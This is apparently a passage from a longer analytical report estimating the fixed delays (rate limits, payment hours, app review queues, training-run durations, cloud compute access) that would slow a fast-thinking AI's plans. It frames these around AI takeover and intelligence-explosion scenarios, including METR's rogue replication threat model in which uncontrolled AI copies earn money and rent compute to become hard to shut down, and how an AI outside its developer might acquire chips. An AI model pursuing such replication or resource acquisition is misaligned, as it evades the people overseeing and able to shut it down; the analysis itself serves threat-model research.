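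Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use of a model can grow. Each minute, usage can rise only one step above its recent peak. The step size varies by model, but if it were 100,000 tokens, going from 100,000 tokens per minute to 2 million would take 19 minutes. Monthly spending caps, which range from $500 on the lowest standard tier to $200,000 on the highest, can cause much longer waits. A customer who reaches the cap on the third of the month has to wait about four weeks, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher cap sooner. The company's reasons resemble GitHub's, but it also wants to share capacity fairly and protect customers from spending more than they intended.

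### Bank payments

American banks send each other large payments over the Fedwire Funds Service, which the Federal Reserve Banks operate. A payment is immediate and cannot be reversed, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025), so the service causes almost no delay while it is open. It runs for 22 hours for each weekday except holidays, from 9 p.m. Eastern Time the evening before until 7 p.m. Fedwire is therefore closed for 50 hours every weekend, from Friday evening to Sunday evening, or for 74 hours if Monday is a holiday.

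In a week without holidays, the service is closed for 58 of the 168 hours. A payment order that arrives at a random time has about a one in three chance of arriving while the service is closed. The average wait is seven and a half hours, including orders that arrive while the service is open and have no wait. A customer may wait longer, because banks set their own deadlines for accepting orders.

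The wait comes from rules about opening hours, not from technical necessity. The Federal Reserve Board (2025) has decided to add Sundays and weekday holidays to the operating schedule, which will shorten the weekend closure to 26 hours, but no earlier than 2028. Its formal notice gives 2028 or 2029 as the expected date, so that the Board and the banks have time to prepare. For smaller payments, the Federal Reserve's newer FedNow service already runs all day, every day.

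### Blockchain confirmation

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep without a central operator. On Bitcoin's blockchain, computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions. Each later block makes it harder for anyone to replace the earlier ones. Recipients of large payments commonly wait for six blocks, which takes about an hour because the network produces one about every ten minutes.

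The time a block takes varies because finding an answer depends on luck. About 5 per cent of blocks take more than half an hour, and six blocks take more than an hour and a half about 12 per cent of the time. Faster computers shorten the wait only temporarily, because after every 2,016 blocks, or roughly two weeks, the software makes the puzzle harder if blocks have been arriving too quickly.

The ten-minute interval between blocks is a rule that gives news of each block time to spread. If blocks came too quickly, computers in different places would often add conflicting ones. No company can grant a customer an exception. When the network is busy, a higher fee can secure a place in the next block, but it doesn't make that block come sooner. The recipient can accept a payment after fewer blocks by taking more risk. Some other blockchains confirm transactions within seconds or minutes.

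### Cached internet addresses

Computers find a website by looking up its name in the domain name system, a directory that translates names into numerical addresses. To avoid repeating the lookup every time, they keep a copy of the address for a period that the owner of the name chooses, commonly between five minutes and a day. If the owner moves the site to a new address, some visitors keep going to the old one until their copies expire.

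If copies of a site's address are kept for 24 hours, a change of address can take a full day to reach everyone. The owner can first shorten this period to five minutes, wait a day for the older copies to expire and then change the address. Visitors then see the change within about five minutes. The total time is no shorter, but the agent can do other work while it waits, so the wait need not delay the rest of the plan. A completely new site usually avoids the wait because nobody has an old copy of its address.

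This wait has a technical purpose, since copies reduce traffic and make pages load faster, but the owner chooses its length. It is probably the easiest of these cycles to plan around.

### The queue for app review

Apple reviews every app and update before it appears in the App Store. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) reports Apple's figures for the 12 weeks before 20 October. The company handled about 378,000 submissions per week. Reviews took a day and a half on average, although minor updates typically took 14 hours. Several studios told the site they had waited for weeks. One had five apps in the queue for more than a week, and Google had approved all five for its own store within 24 hours.

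Apple's other statements are more optimistic. It claims on its *App Review* page, copied in August 2026, that it reviews 90 per cent of submissions in less than 24 hours. In July it told a newspaper that it approved 90 per cent within 48 hours, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is on pace to add 1 million new apps* (2026). A confirmation email from the same month, which a developer quotes in *After 16 days, it's still Waiting for Review* (2026), gives times of 24 hours for half of all apps and 48 hours for more than 90 per cent.

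Some of these figures can be true together if a minority of submissions waits very long. If 90 per cent of reviews take less than 24 hours and the average is 36 hours, the remaining tenth must take at least six days on average. That would fit the studios' complaints, especially as Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it gives priority to updates of existing apps and that some new apps need extra scrutiny. The average is therefore a poor guide to how long a plan that depends on a new app would have to wait.

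Review probably takes up very little of the wait. *KI-App-Flut*, a German article from November 2026, reports a developer's compilation of Apple's figures, which shows just under 500 employees handling the 378,000 weekly submissions. In a 40-hour week, each employee would have about three minutes per submission, though the true figure may differ because Apple has automated part of the work. But with an average wait of 1.5 days, about 81,000 submissions are in the system at any moment, and most are presumably waiting for someone to open them.

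Such a queue can lengthen quickly. If submissions exceed Apple's review capacity by 10 per cent for ten weeks, the backlog grows by a week's work, and a new submission waits a week longer. Almost 560,000 new apps appeared in the store in the first half of 2026, compared with about 600,000 in the whole of 2025. TechSpot attributes the rise in submissions mainly to people with little programming experience who use AI tools. By speeding up app development, AI has probably lengthened the wait for review.

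Google warned developers in early 2025 that reviews of app changes in its store could take from a few hours to seven days, and longer in exceptional cases. It advised them to allow at least a week between submission and launch. The studios' waits in 2026 were much shorter. Both stores' rules require review, but how long it takes depends on the number of submissions relative to the staff and software available to handle them.

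### Limits that people can change

Someone who expects digital plans to be fast could object that companies set nearly all of these limits and can raise them. GitHub triples the hourly request limit for approved apps of its large business customers, which cuts the time for a million requests from 8.3 days to 2.8. An organisation that runs GitHub's software on its own server can set its own limits there, according to GitHub's documentation. Anthropic raises limits on request. Apple offers faster reviews for urgent bug fixes and for apps tied to an event.

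Services also provide ways to do more within a limit. GitHub's interface for large files handles 100 files per request by default, so a million files need only 10,000 requests. Anthropic doesn't count most text already stored on its servers from earlier requests toward its rate limits. A customer allowed 2 million tokens per minute can therefore send 10 million if 80 per cent of them aren't counted. A developer who needs to reach people quickly can publish a website or a Mac program. *KI-App-Flut* points out that downloading Mac programs from developers' own sites has been normal for years.

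The objection is largely right about rate limits. A million requests take 200 hours for an ordinary user who does the job in the most obvious way, but a well-funded organisation with a legitimate reason could often finish in a few hours or days. The published limits can also fall, and GitHub reserves the right to change some of its limits without notice.

Getting a higher limit can also take time. Anthropic starts some new customers below its standard limits and raises them as the account builds up a history, so money alone may not be enough on the first day. Special requests have to wait for someone at the company to consider them.

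Queues are harder to shorten than rate limits are to raise, because letting one user skip ahead makes the others wait longer. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, predicts that the company will start to charge for frequent updates and for faster reviews. *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his prediction and a developer's proposal for a trusted-developer programme. Either change could let some developers get through the queue within hours, but reviewing everyone's apps faster would take more staff or more automation.

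Shared systems such as Fedwire change most slowly, since thousands of banks have to adapt together. The Federal Reserve Board announced in October 2025 that Fedwire would open on Sundays, and the earliest start date it has given is more than two years after the announcement.

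## Training and fine-tuning runs

A plan that relies on an existing AI model can start immediately, but one that needs a more capable model must first wait for a training run, the continuous computation that produces a new model from data. The largest runs last about three months, longer than almost any wait in the last section. Most of that time is spent on arithmetic. An AI that thinks faster doesn't make the chips calculate faster, though it may find a way to train the model with fewer calculations.

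### Operations, chips and utilisation

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to make the predictions slightly better. For each token, this takes about six operations (additions or multiplications) per parameter: two for the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with N parameters and D tokens of training text therefore needs about C = 6ND operations. The duration of the run is

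T = C/(n × f × u)

where n is the number of chips, f is the number of operations per second that one chip can perform at best, and u is the utilisation, the share of that speed which the chips achieve in practice. *DES-LOC* (2025), a paper on training with less communication between chips, builds its estimate of wall-clock time from similar quantities and adds the time that chips spend exchanging data.

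xAI's Grok 3, published in February 2025, can serve as an example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that its training took 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations (35 followed by 25 zeros). xAI reportedly used about 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a utilisation of 45 per cent, the run would take

3.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.45) ≈ 7.8 million seconds

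or 90 days, which is the duration in Epoch's table. I chose the 45 per cent to make the figures fit, so the match only shows that they are compatible.

Training a large model on a single chip would take years, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). Grok 3 would take about 25,000 years. Doubling the number of chips would shorten a 90-day run to 45 days if utilisation stayed the same.

### Updates that wait for one another

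Adding chips can't make a run arbitrarily short, despite what the formula suggests, because training proceeds in updates. In each update, the program processes a batch of text, commonly millions of tokens, and then changes all the parameters at once. The next update starts from the changed parameters, so it can't begin until the previous one has finished.

Within each update, the text passes through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass back through them in reverse. The calculations for a layer can't start until those for the one before it in the pass have finished. *Power Lines* (2025) points out that if all the calculations for a token could run at the same time, the duration of a run would depend only on the number of updates.

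Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, work out the shortest possible duration of a run with any number of chips. They treat the model as a stack of L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications. An update needs both multiplications on the way forward and two more on the way back, which makes four per block. Each takes at least a time t, its latency, however small the piece of work. With D tokens of text and b tokens per batch, there are D/b updates, so

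T ≥ 4 × L × t × (D/b)

The assumed time per multiplication, t, is 9 microseconds. Of this, 4.5 microseconds is the A100's minimum, and the rest allows for signals between chips. With 100 blocks, an update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Dividing by six times the number of parameters gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, another of the paper's values, training takes 3.9 million updates and the floor is 3.9 hours. The actual run took 89 days, more than 500 times as long. Meta's batch sizes and number of layers differ from these round values, but not by enough to explain the difference. Nearly all of the 89 days was spent on work that more chips could in principle have shared.

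Larger training runs have a longer minimum duration because larger models need more text. The paper uses a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a run with a hundred times as many operations has ten times as many parameters, tokens and updates, so its minimum duration is ten times as long.

| Operations in the run | Parameters under the rule | Updates | Shortest duration |
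|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ (as many as Grok 3) | 1.7 trillion | 8.5 million | 8.5 hours |
| 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 144 million | 6 days |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 408 trillion | 2 billion | 85 days |

The last row shows roughly the largest run that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anyone could finish in three months with present technology. That run is about 57,000 times the size of Grok 3's.

Extra chips add nothing once a run reaches the floor, and they lose much of their value before it gets near. The more chips share the work, the more time they spend moving data. In the paper's simulations, this problem starts at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations for a three-month run on H100s. Beyond that point, eight times as many chips typically do only four to five times as much work per second.

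### Larger batches

A developer can also reduce the number of updates by putting more text into each batch. This works well up to a size known as the critical batch size. A batch is a sample, and a larger sample gives a better estimate of how the parameters should change, but at some point the estimate is good enough. According to a conjecture that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, an update achieves a fraction

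1/(1 + B/b)

of the greatest possible improvement, where B is the critical batch size. A batch of size B achieves half of it, and a batch ten times larger achieves 91 per cent. The larger batches cut the number of updates by 45 per cent, but each one takes ten times as much computation.

The critical batch size grows as the model improves. *Seesaw* (2025) reports that recent large runs start with small batches and gradually enlarge them, which shortens training without making the model worse. Nobody knows how far this growth will continue in larger models, and the floor depends heavily on it. Under an optimistic assumption, the largest three-month run rises from 2 × 10³¹ operations to 3 × 10³⁶, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Wider models with fewer layers would also lower the floor, as would faster connections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that latency can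 fall by much more than a factor of ten with technology similar to today's.

However, a more recent paper found that smaller batches, which require more updates in sequence, can work better when developers run out of new text and have to train on the same text many times (Min 2026, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*). A model then starts to memorise its training data, and small batches seem to delay this because their gradient estimates are noisier. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best batch had 64 sequences of text, while developers of similar models have used between 512 and 2,048.

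Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The best result would take about 214 passes through the text and 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds per update, the run would last 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. Splitting the model over eight times as many chips would make the run 3.75 times faster, cutting it to six years, and in Min's simulation a further split brings no gain.

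The latency formula would allow the same 340 million updates in two weeks. The two results differ so much because Min simulates an H100 cluster, including its communication delays, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate a limit that no cluster could beat. Real systems may therefore stop benefiting from more chips long before they reach the theoretical limit. Min calls the example illustrative because the largest model in the experiments was almost fifty times smaller than the one in the example. A developer in a hurry would accept a somewhat worse model, and in Min's experiments larger batches gave better results when the deadline was short.

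### Ninety days, again and again

Epoch AI's table of past training runs goes up to July 2025 and leaves out models that developers fine-tuned from existing ones. These are some of the largest language models in it:

| Model | Published | Operations | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 15 days |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
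| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 3, training computation grew more than a thousandfold and training time grew sixfold. Almost all of that increase in time came before 2023. Grok 3 required nearly 17 times as many operations as GPT-4 but took slightly less time to train, because xAI used more and faster chips.

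In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020. It expected runs to reach about nine months around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029) if the trend continued. The last four models in the table give little support for that projection. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues still put the length of current runs at three months or more in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, though they rely on Epoch's data for this.

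### When a longer run stops paying

The nine-month figure comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which considers a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but starting later lets the developer buy better chips and use better algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length x that ends at the deadline gets an amount of useful computation proportional to x × e^(−gx). This is greatest when x = 1/g, so a developer planning a longer run would get more useful computation by starting later.

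Epoch's 2025 update assumes that algorithms improve threefold per year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. These correspond to continuous annual growth rates of 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile training run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in these inputs gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The model is a weak account of how developers choose the length of a run. New chips appear every year or two, so waiting two months usually doesn't get a developer better ones. The chips in past runs were about two and a half years old on average, which is hard to reconcile with developers waiting for the newest hardware. Developers can also keep using their chips after a run, but the model includes the full purchase price in the cost of that run. The model works better as an upper limit on run length. Only two runs in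 Epoch's table lasted longer than 8.6 months, and both trained systems to play games.

A developer who rents chips has even less reason to do a long training run. Sevilla and colleagues expect such a developer to wait and then train briefly on many more chips. An AI trying to act quickly would do the same if it could get the chips.

The argument also implies that runs should get shorter as research speeds up. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, g would be about 8.6 per year and the longest worthwhile run would be about six weeks. A three-month run would then produce a model that was already out of date when training ended.

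### Retraining when AI improves AI

Some takeover scenarios begin with a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research. Better software makes them better researchers, so they improve the software faster and faster on the same chips. Each new generation of models may need a new training run, and if every run takes three months, the process might be much slower than the pace of research alone would suggest.

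Tom Davidson's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) examines this objection. Davidson measures progress in software doublings, each of which lets developers get the same result from half the computation. He roughly estimates that after AI has fully automated the research, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, but the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

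Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, so halving the cycle time requires halving both the research time and the training time. Five software doublings halve the research time. Davidson uses a sixth to halve the training time, since an equally capable model then needs only half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after every six software doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. Retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most, because if one doubling had been enough without retraining, two would be needed with it.

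He adds the condition that developers can spread training over enough chips. The latency formula gives an idea of when that condition would fail. A run of 10²⁹ operations that takes 100 days has a floor of six days. Eight doublings used entirely for speed would cut 100 days on the same chips to 1/256 of that time, or 9.4 hours. The smaller run has a floor of about 9 hours, so a ninth doubling would gain much less. Poor utilisation would probably slow training before then.

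Davidson's second approach is a spreadsheet model, and its results give less support to the idea of a fast explosion. It starts with an AI that took 10²⁹ operations and 100 days to train, and with algorithms that improve about ten times faster than today's. In one version, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half of the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining. The table gives the number of months until software quality becomes infinite in the model, though real software would reach some limit before that.

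| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

In the middle row, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Under the simple theory, retraining made it only 20 per cent longer.

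The results differ mainly because, in the simple theory, training runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so they are already short by the time research is ten times faster than today. The spreadsheet starts with research at that speed but a run that still took 100 days. Because that run was so long, new training adds to it slowly. Total effective training has grown by only 60 per cent after 60 days, and is two and a half times the original after 100 days. Halving the computing power for research also slows the retraining version from the first day.

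The 30-day column is the better guide if AI takes over the research gradually, because developers would have time and reason to shorten their runs. The six-week limit calculated in the previous section applies only to the spreadsheet's starting pace, so a developer who saw the acceleration coming would no longer be planning 100-day runs. The 100-day column is the better guide if a sudden breakthrough lets AI take over the research.

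Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more cautious. They calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks, and two and a half years' worth would happen during a three-month training run. They name long training runs as one possible bottleneck and say there is no direct evidence of how much it would matter.

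### Experiments that can't be divided

A final training run is the last in a series. Researchers find better algorithms by testing them, often in smaller runs, and many tests depend on the results of earlier ones. More computing power lets researchers run more series of experiments side by side, but Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that it doesn't shorten any one series. Faster chips would shorten a series, and so would a method that needs fewer experiments.

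Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many there are, they won't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such aids parallelization technology. In AI research, this includes software that coordinates teams of agents so that they don't duplicate each other's work.

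He argues that standard growth models leave this out. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Davidson's calculations use such models, so even his figure of five months without retraining may be too short.

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate only once. He has no measurements to show which case applies, but suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents stop helping.

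He doesn't think these limits will necessarily delay an explosion. AI researchers can share code and results instantly, and they may become more intelligent as well as more numerous. A more intelligent researcher might choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

### Fine-tuning

Developers can make many changes to a model by fine-tuning it instead of training a new one. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, usually on far less text. The same formula gives its duration. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, about as much text as a thousand books, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would finish in 3.6 hours, and 64 of them in 27 minutes. Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would take 150,000 times as much computation.

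At this scale, preparing the examples and testing the result may well take longer than the training. Writing the examples is thinking time, because an AI can do it quickly, but testing is fixed time.

### Learning from long attempts

Reinforcement learning takes longer than other training runs of the same size. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. If the score depends on the final result, the model can't learn from an attempt until the attempt ends.

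The length of the attempts therefore sets a minimum time for the whole run. The table assumes 1,000 updates, each waiting for a new set of attempts, and ignores the time the updates themselves take. The last column assumes that the model's own computation takes no time but that programs outside it still take 60 per cent of each attempt's original time, about the share that Zhu and colleagues measured in everyday programming.

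| Length of one attempt | 1,000 updates | 1,000 updates with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 2.1 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 25 days |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 200 days |

Running a thousand attempts at once takes no longer than running one, as long as there are enough chips and none of the attempts is unusually slow, but together they produce only one update. Under these assumptions, a model would need most of a year to learn from tasks that take a working day, however many chips its developers had.

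Larger batches can reduce the number of updates here too. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that on two sets of tasks, models learned about equally well from a given number of attempts whatever the batch size, provided the size of each update was changed to suit. Over the range of batch sizes where this holds, doubling the attempts per update would halve the number of updates and shorten the run from 333 days to 167. The paper also notes that generating twice as many attempts on the same chips can take less than twice as long.

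Developers can also avoid some of the waiting by updating the model with finished attempts while slower ones continue, although the late results then come from an older version of the model. Scoring intermediate steps can also reduce the wait. Training on short tasks saves the most time of these options if the skill carries over to long ones.

Training times vary widely among game-playing systems. In Epoch AI's table, AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, took one day. AlphaStar took 44 days to learn the strategy game StarCraft II. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, took 296 days, the longest run in the table. These systems practised in simulated games, where attempts are easy to repeat and the score is clear. A model that had to learn from real negotiations or real customers would have to wait for people during every attempt.

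### Plans that need no training

Whether these durations matter depends on what the existing model can already do. Forethought's note lists improvements that take effect without retraining, including better prompts (the instructions a model receives), better tools and more efficient inference (running a finished model). A developer can make inference more efficient by storing the model's parameters with fewer digits, for instance. If each copy then needs half the computation, the same chips can immediately run twice as many copies.

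A model can also think for longer before it acts. At a high speedup factor, this adds little time to a step, while a training run to achieve the same improvement might take weeks. Davidson expects large gains of these kinds could allow a very fast explosion without new runs. Chan and colleagues agree that repeatedly improving the same model might avoid long runs, but consider it unclear how far this can go.

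One limit is the lack of training data on new techniques. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that today's models learned established AI techniques from millions of articles, discussions and programs, but a technique that an AI has just invented has no such literature. Explaining the technique in the prompt may help less than expected, because current models need many examples to master something new. The AI could write the examples itself and train on them, which would take more computation and time. Forethought expects this to slow each stage of an intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating.

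A plan with modest aims may not need any training. When a plan does need it, the run can often overlap with other steps. Suppose a plan has 60 days of other work, and the last 20 need a new model that takes 90 days to train. The first 40 days of work can be done during the run, so the plan takes 110 days. If the model needs only a day of fine-tuning, the plan takes 60 days. But if the plan needs three new generations, each of which has to help design the next, the runs alone take 270 days, and the first 40 days of other work add nothing to the total.

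## Getting access to more computing power

An AI needs chips to do a new training run or to run more copies of itself. How long it takes to get them depends mostly on where the AI starts. An AI on a large developer's cluster (a group of connected computers that work as one) already has thousands of chips. An AI outside the developer's systems, with a single rented server, has to get the rest from someone else, and that wait could be most of the time its plan takes.

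### Starting inside a large cluster

An AI in this position may not need more hardware for a long time, since the cluster should have room for the millions of copies that Amodei expects. The developer will already be using its chips for research, training and inference, the uses listed in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the AI has a tenth of the chips and the developer assigns it the rest, its computing power grows tenfold as soon as the other programs stop. Stopping and starting programs takes minutes or hours, so most of the delay comes from people deciding whether to reassign the chips.

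The delay gets much longer once the AI needs more computing power than the developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

Even the largest companies have trouble getting computing power faster. In spring 2026, OpenAI's finance chief said that she spent much of her time looking for computing power that was available soon and that OpenAI was shelving projects for lack of it, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Google designs its own AI chips, yet it pays the rocket company SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models), or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. *Sold Out*, a July 2026 newsletter on the chip supply chain, describes this arrangement as a stopgap.

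### An ordinary customer's path

Cloud providers rent out computers in their data centres over the internet. A new customer opens an account and provides a payment method, which the provider checks. This usually takes minutes, but it can take a day or more if staff have to review the details. Card payments go through immediately, but a large bank transfer may have to wait until the payment system opens.

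The customer then needs a high enough quota, which is the cap on how many machines of one type an account may run at once. New accounts often start with a low or zero quota for GPU machines. Software may approve a small increase immediately, but large requests tend to go to staff, who can take days.

With a quota in place, the customer can request a machine on demand and get one if any are free, or reserve machines for set dates. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells such reservations for AI chips as Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a customer can book a block up to eight weeks before it starts and keep it for up to 182 days. One block contains up to 64 machines, and a customer can hold up to 256 across several blocks. Since late 2024, a block can also start almost at once if machines are free, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity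 Blocks now supports instant start times and extensions* (2024). The same announcement equates 64 machines with 512 GPUs, so 256 machines have 2,048.

Starting a machine takes minutes, and copying a large model onto it can take longer. A one-terabyte file takes 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second.

Almost all of the time it takes to get more computing power is fixed. Suppose a person needs two hours to compare providers and fill in forms. The account check then takes an hour, the quota decision takes two days, the reservation begins a week later, and start-up takes half an hour. The person has the machines after nine days and three and a half hours. An AI with a speedup factor of 100 does the person's two hours of work in 72 seconds and has the machines after about nine days and one and a half hours.

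A fast AI could save time by asking many providers at once. If ten providers each had an independent 50% chance of having a server free today, the chance that none did would be less than one in a thousand. In a general shortage, providers run out together, so the real chance of failure would be higher.

### Why large orders wait longer

A provider with 1,000 servers, of which customers are using 990, can hand over one server immediately. A customer who wants 64 has to wait for 54 more to become free. If customers return five servers an hour and other people take four of them, the number of free servers grows by one an hour and the wait is 54 hours. If other people take all five, the number never reaches 64 unless the provider holds some back. A reservation for a set date solves this, because the provider can set servers aside as earlier customers finish.

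Under its terms, AWS takes bookings up to eight weeks ahead, but it doesn't promise that a block will be free in that time. It shows customers the future dates on which machines are available. A customer who finds none has to look again later or go elsewhere.

Reservations are also small by the standards of the largest developers. A customer using 2,048 H100s for the full 182 days at 45 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is about 70 per cent of Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4 and a twenty-fourth of its estimate for training Grok 3.

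Larger customers negotiate contracts, often for equipment that isn't installed yet. *Sold Out* mentions a June 2026 agreement between the chip company AMD and the cloud provider Rackspace for 30 megawatts of new equipment, perhaps 15,000 to 20,000 GPUs with their cooling. The first equipment was due in late 2026, about half a year after they signed, and the last in 2028.

| Size of the request | Usual route | Approximate wait |
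|---|---|---|
| 1 server (8 GPUs) | On demand or an immediate reservation | Minutes, if one is free |
| Up to 64 servers (512 GPUs) | One reservation | Minutes to eight weeks, if there is a date |
| Up to 256 servers (2,048 GPUs) | Several reservations | Days to eight weeks, if there are dates |
| Tens of thousands of existing GPUs | A contract with their owner | Weeks to months |
| Tens of thousands of new GPUs | A contract for future capacity | Half a year to more than a year |

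The waits are for a customer who already has an account and a sufficient quota. The fourth row is a rough guess because companies seldom publish how long they negotiated.

The wait for computing power depends on the kind of work as well as the number of chips. A training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly, which usually means chips in one place. Copies of a finished model can run in different data centres, so a customer who wants to run copies can combine many small rentals instead of waiting for a large block.

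### Supply in late 2026

On 23 October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a good part of it for 2028. CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* reports that he meant large blocks of capacity, and that AWS always keeps some machines for customers who rent on demand. A newcomer who wanted a large block from AWS could therefore have to wait more than a year. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that engineers who discussed his remarks said even ordinary machines were hard to get on demand, at AWS and at other providers.

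A week later, Jassy told investors that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the new capacity almost as fast (reported in 鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). At that rate, AWS installs 2,048 chips in eight hours and 100,000 in 16 days. A newcomer therefore waits because other customers have already paid for the chips, even though AWS installs them quickly.

Few rented chips become available, either, because many customers sign contracts for three years or more. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, which is a sixteenfold increase over three years. If most customers sign three-year contracts when the chips are new, the contracts that end this quarter cover only about a sixteenth as much computing power as this quarter's new chips. Some of those customers then renew. Nvidia said in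 November that companies renewing their rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

The same estimate gives a baseline for how fast anyone's computing power can grow. Doubling every nine months means growing 2.5 times a year, compared with about six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. If the nine-month doubling continues, a company that keeps the same share of the world's AI chips needs about 30 months to get ten times as much computing power, and it can go faster only by increasing its share.

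Computing power became easier to rent within weeks of Jassy's remarks. The United States tightened its export rules in November, and data centres in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began to offer their chips to American ones. Renting an Nvidia B300, one of the newest chips then available, cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 a few weeks later, still 58 per cent more than a year before, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Prices for some multi-year contracts fell by 30 to 40 per cent, and sellers with unsold servers offered faster delivery, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which retells a report by The Information. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59 per cent of the participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

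It is less clear that large clusters became easier to get. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the cut but said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising (财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026)). He sells such clusters, so he has an interest in saying this. The fall in prices for long contracts suggests otherwise, but most of these deals are private, so published prices cover only a small part of the market.

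These swings make any single estimate of the wait unreliable. A customer who couldn't find 500 GPUs in October might have had several offers a month later because of a government decision.

### Copies that pay for more copies

An AI outside a developer's cluster would need money to rent computing power. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described one version of this in November 2024 as the rogue replication threat model. In this scenario, AI systems that nobody controls earn money, spend it on computing power, and run more copies of themselves until there are so many that they are hard to shut down. METR saw no decisive barrier to large-scale growth, though its researchers disagreed about how much the threat mattered. Even without such a barrier, growth could take years.

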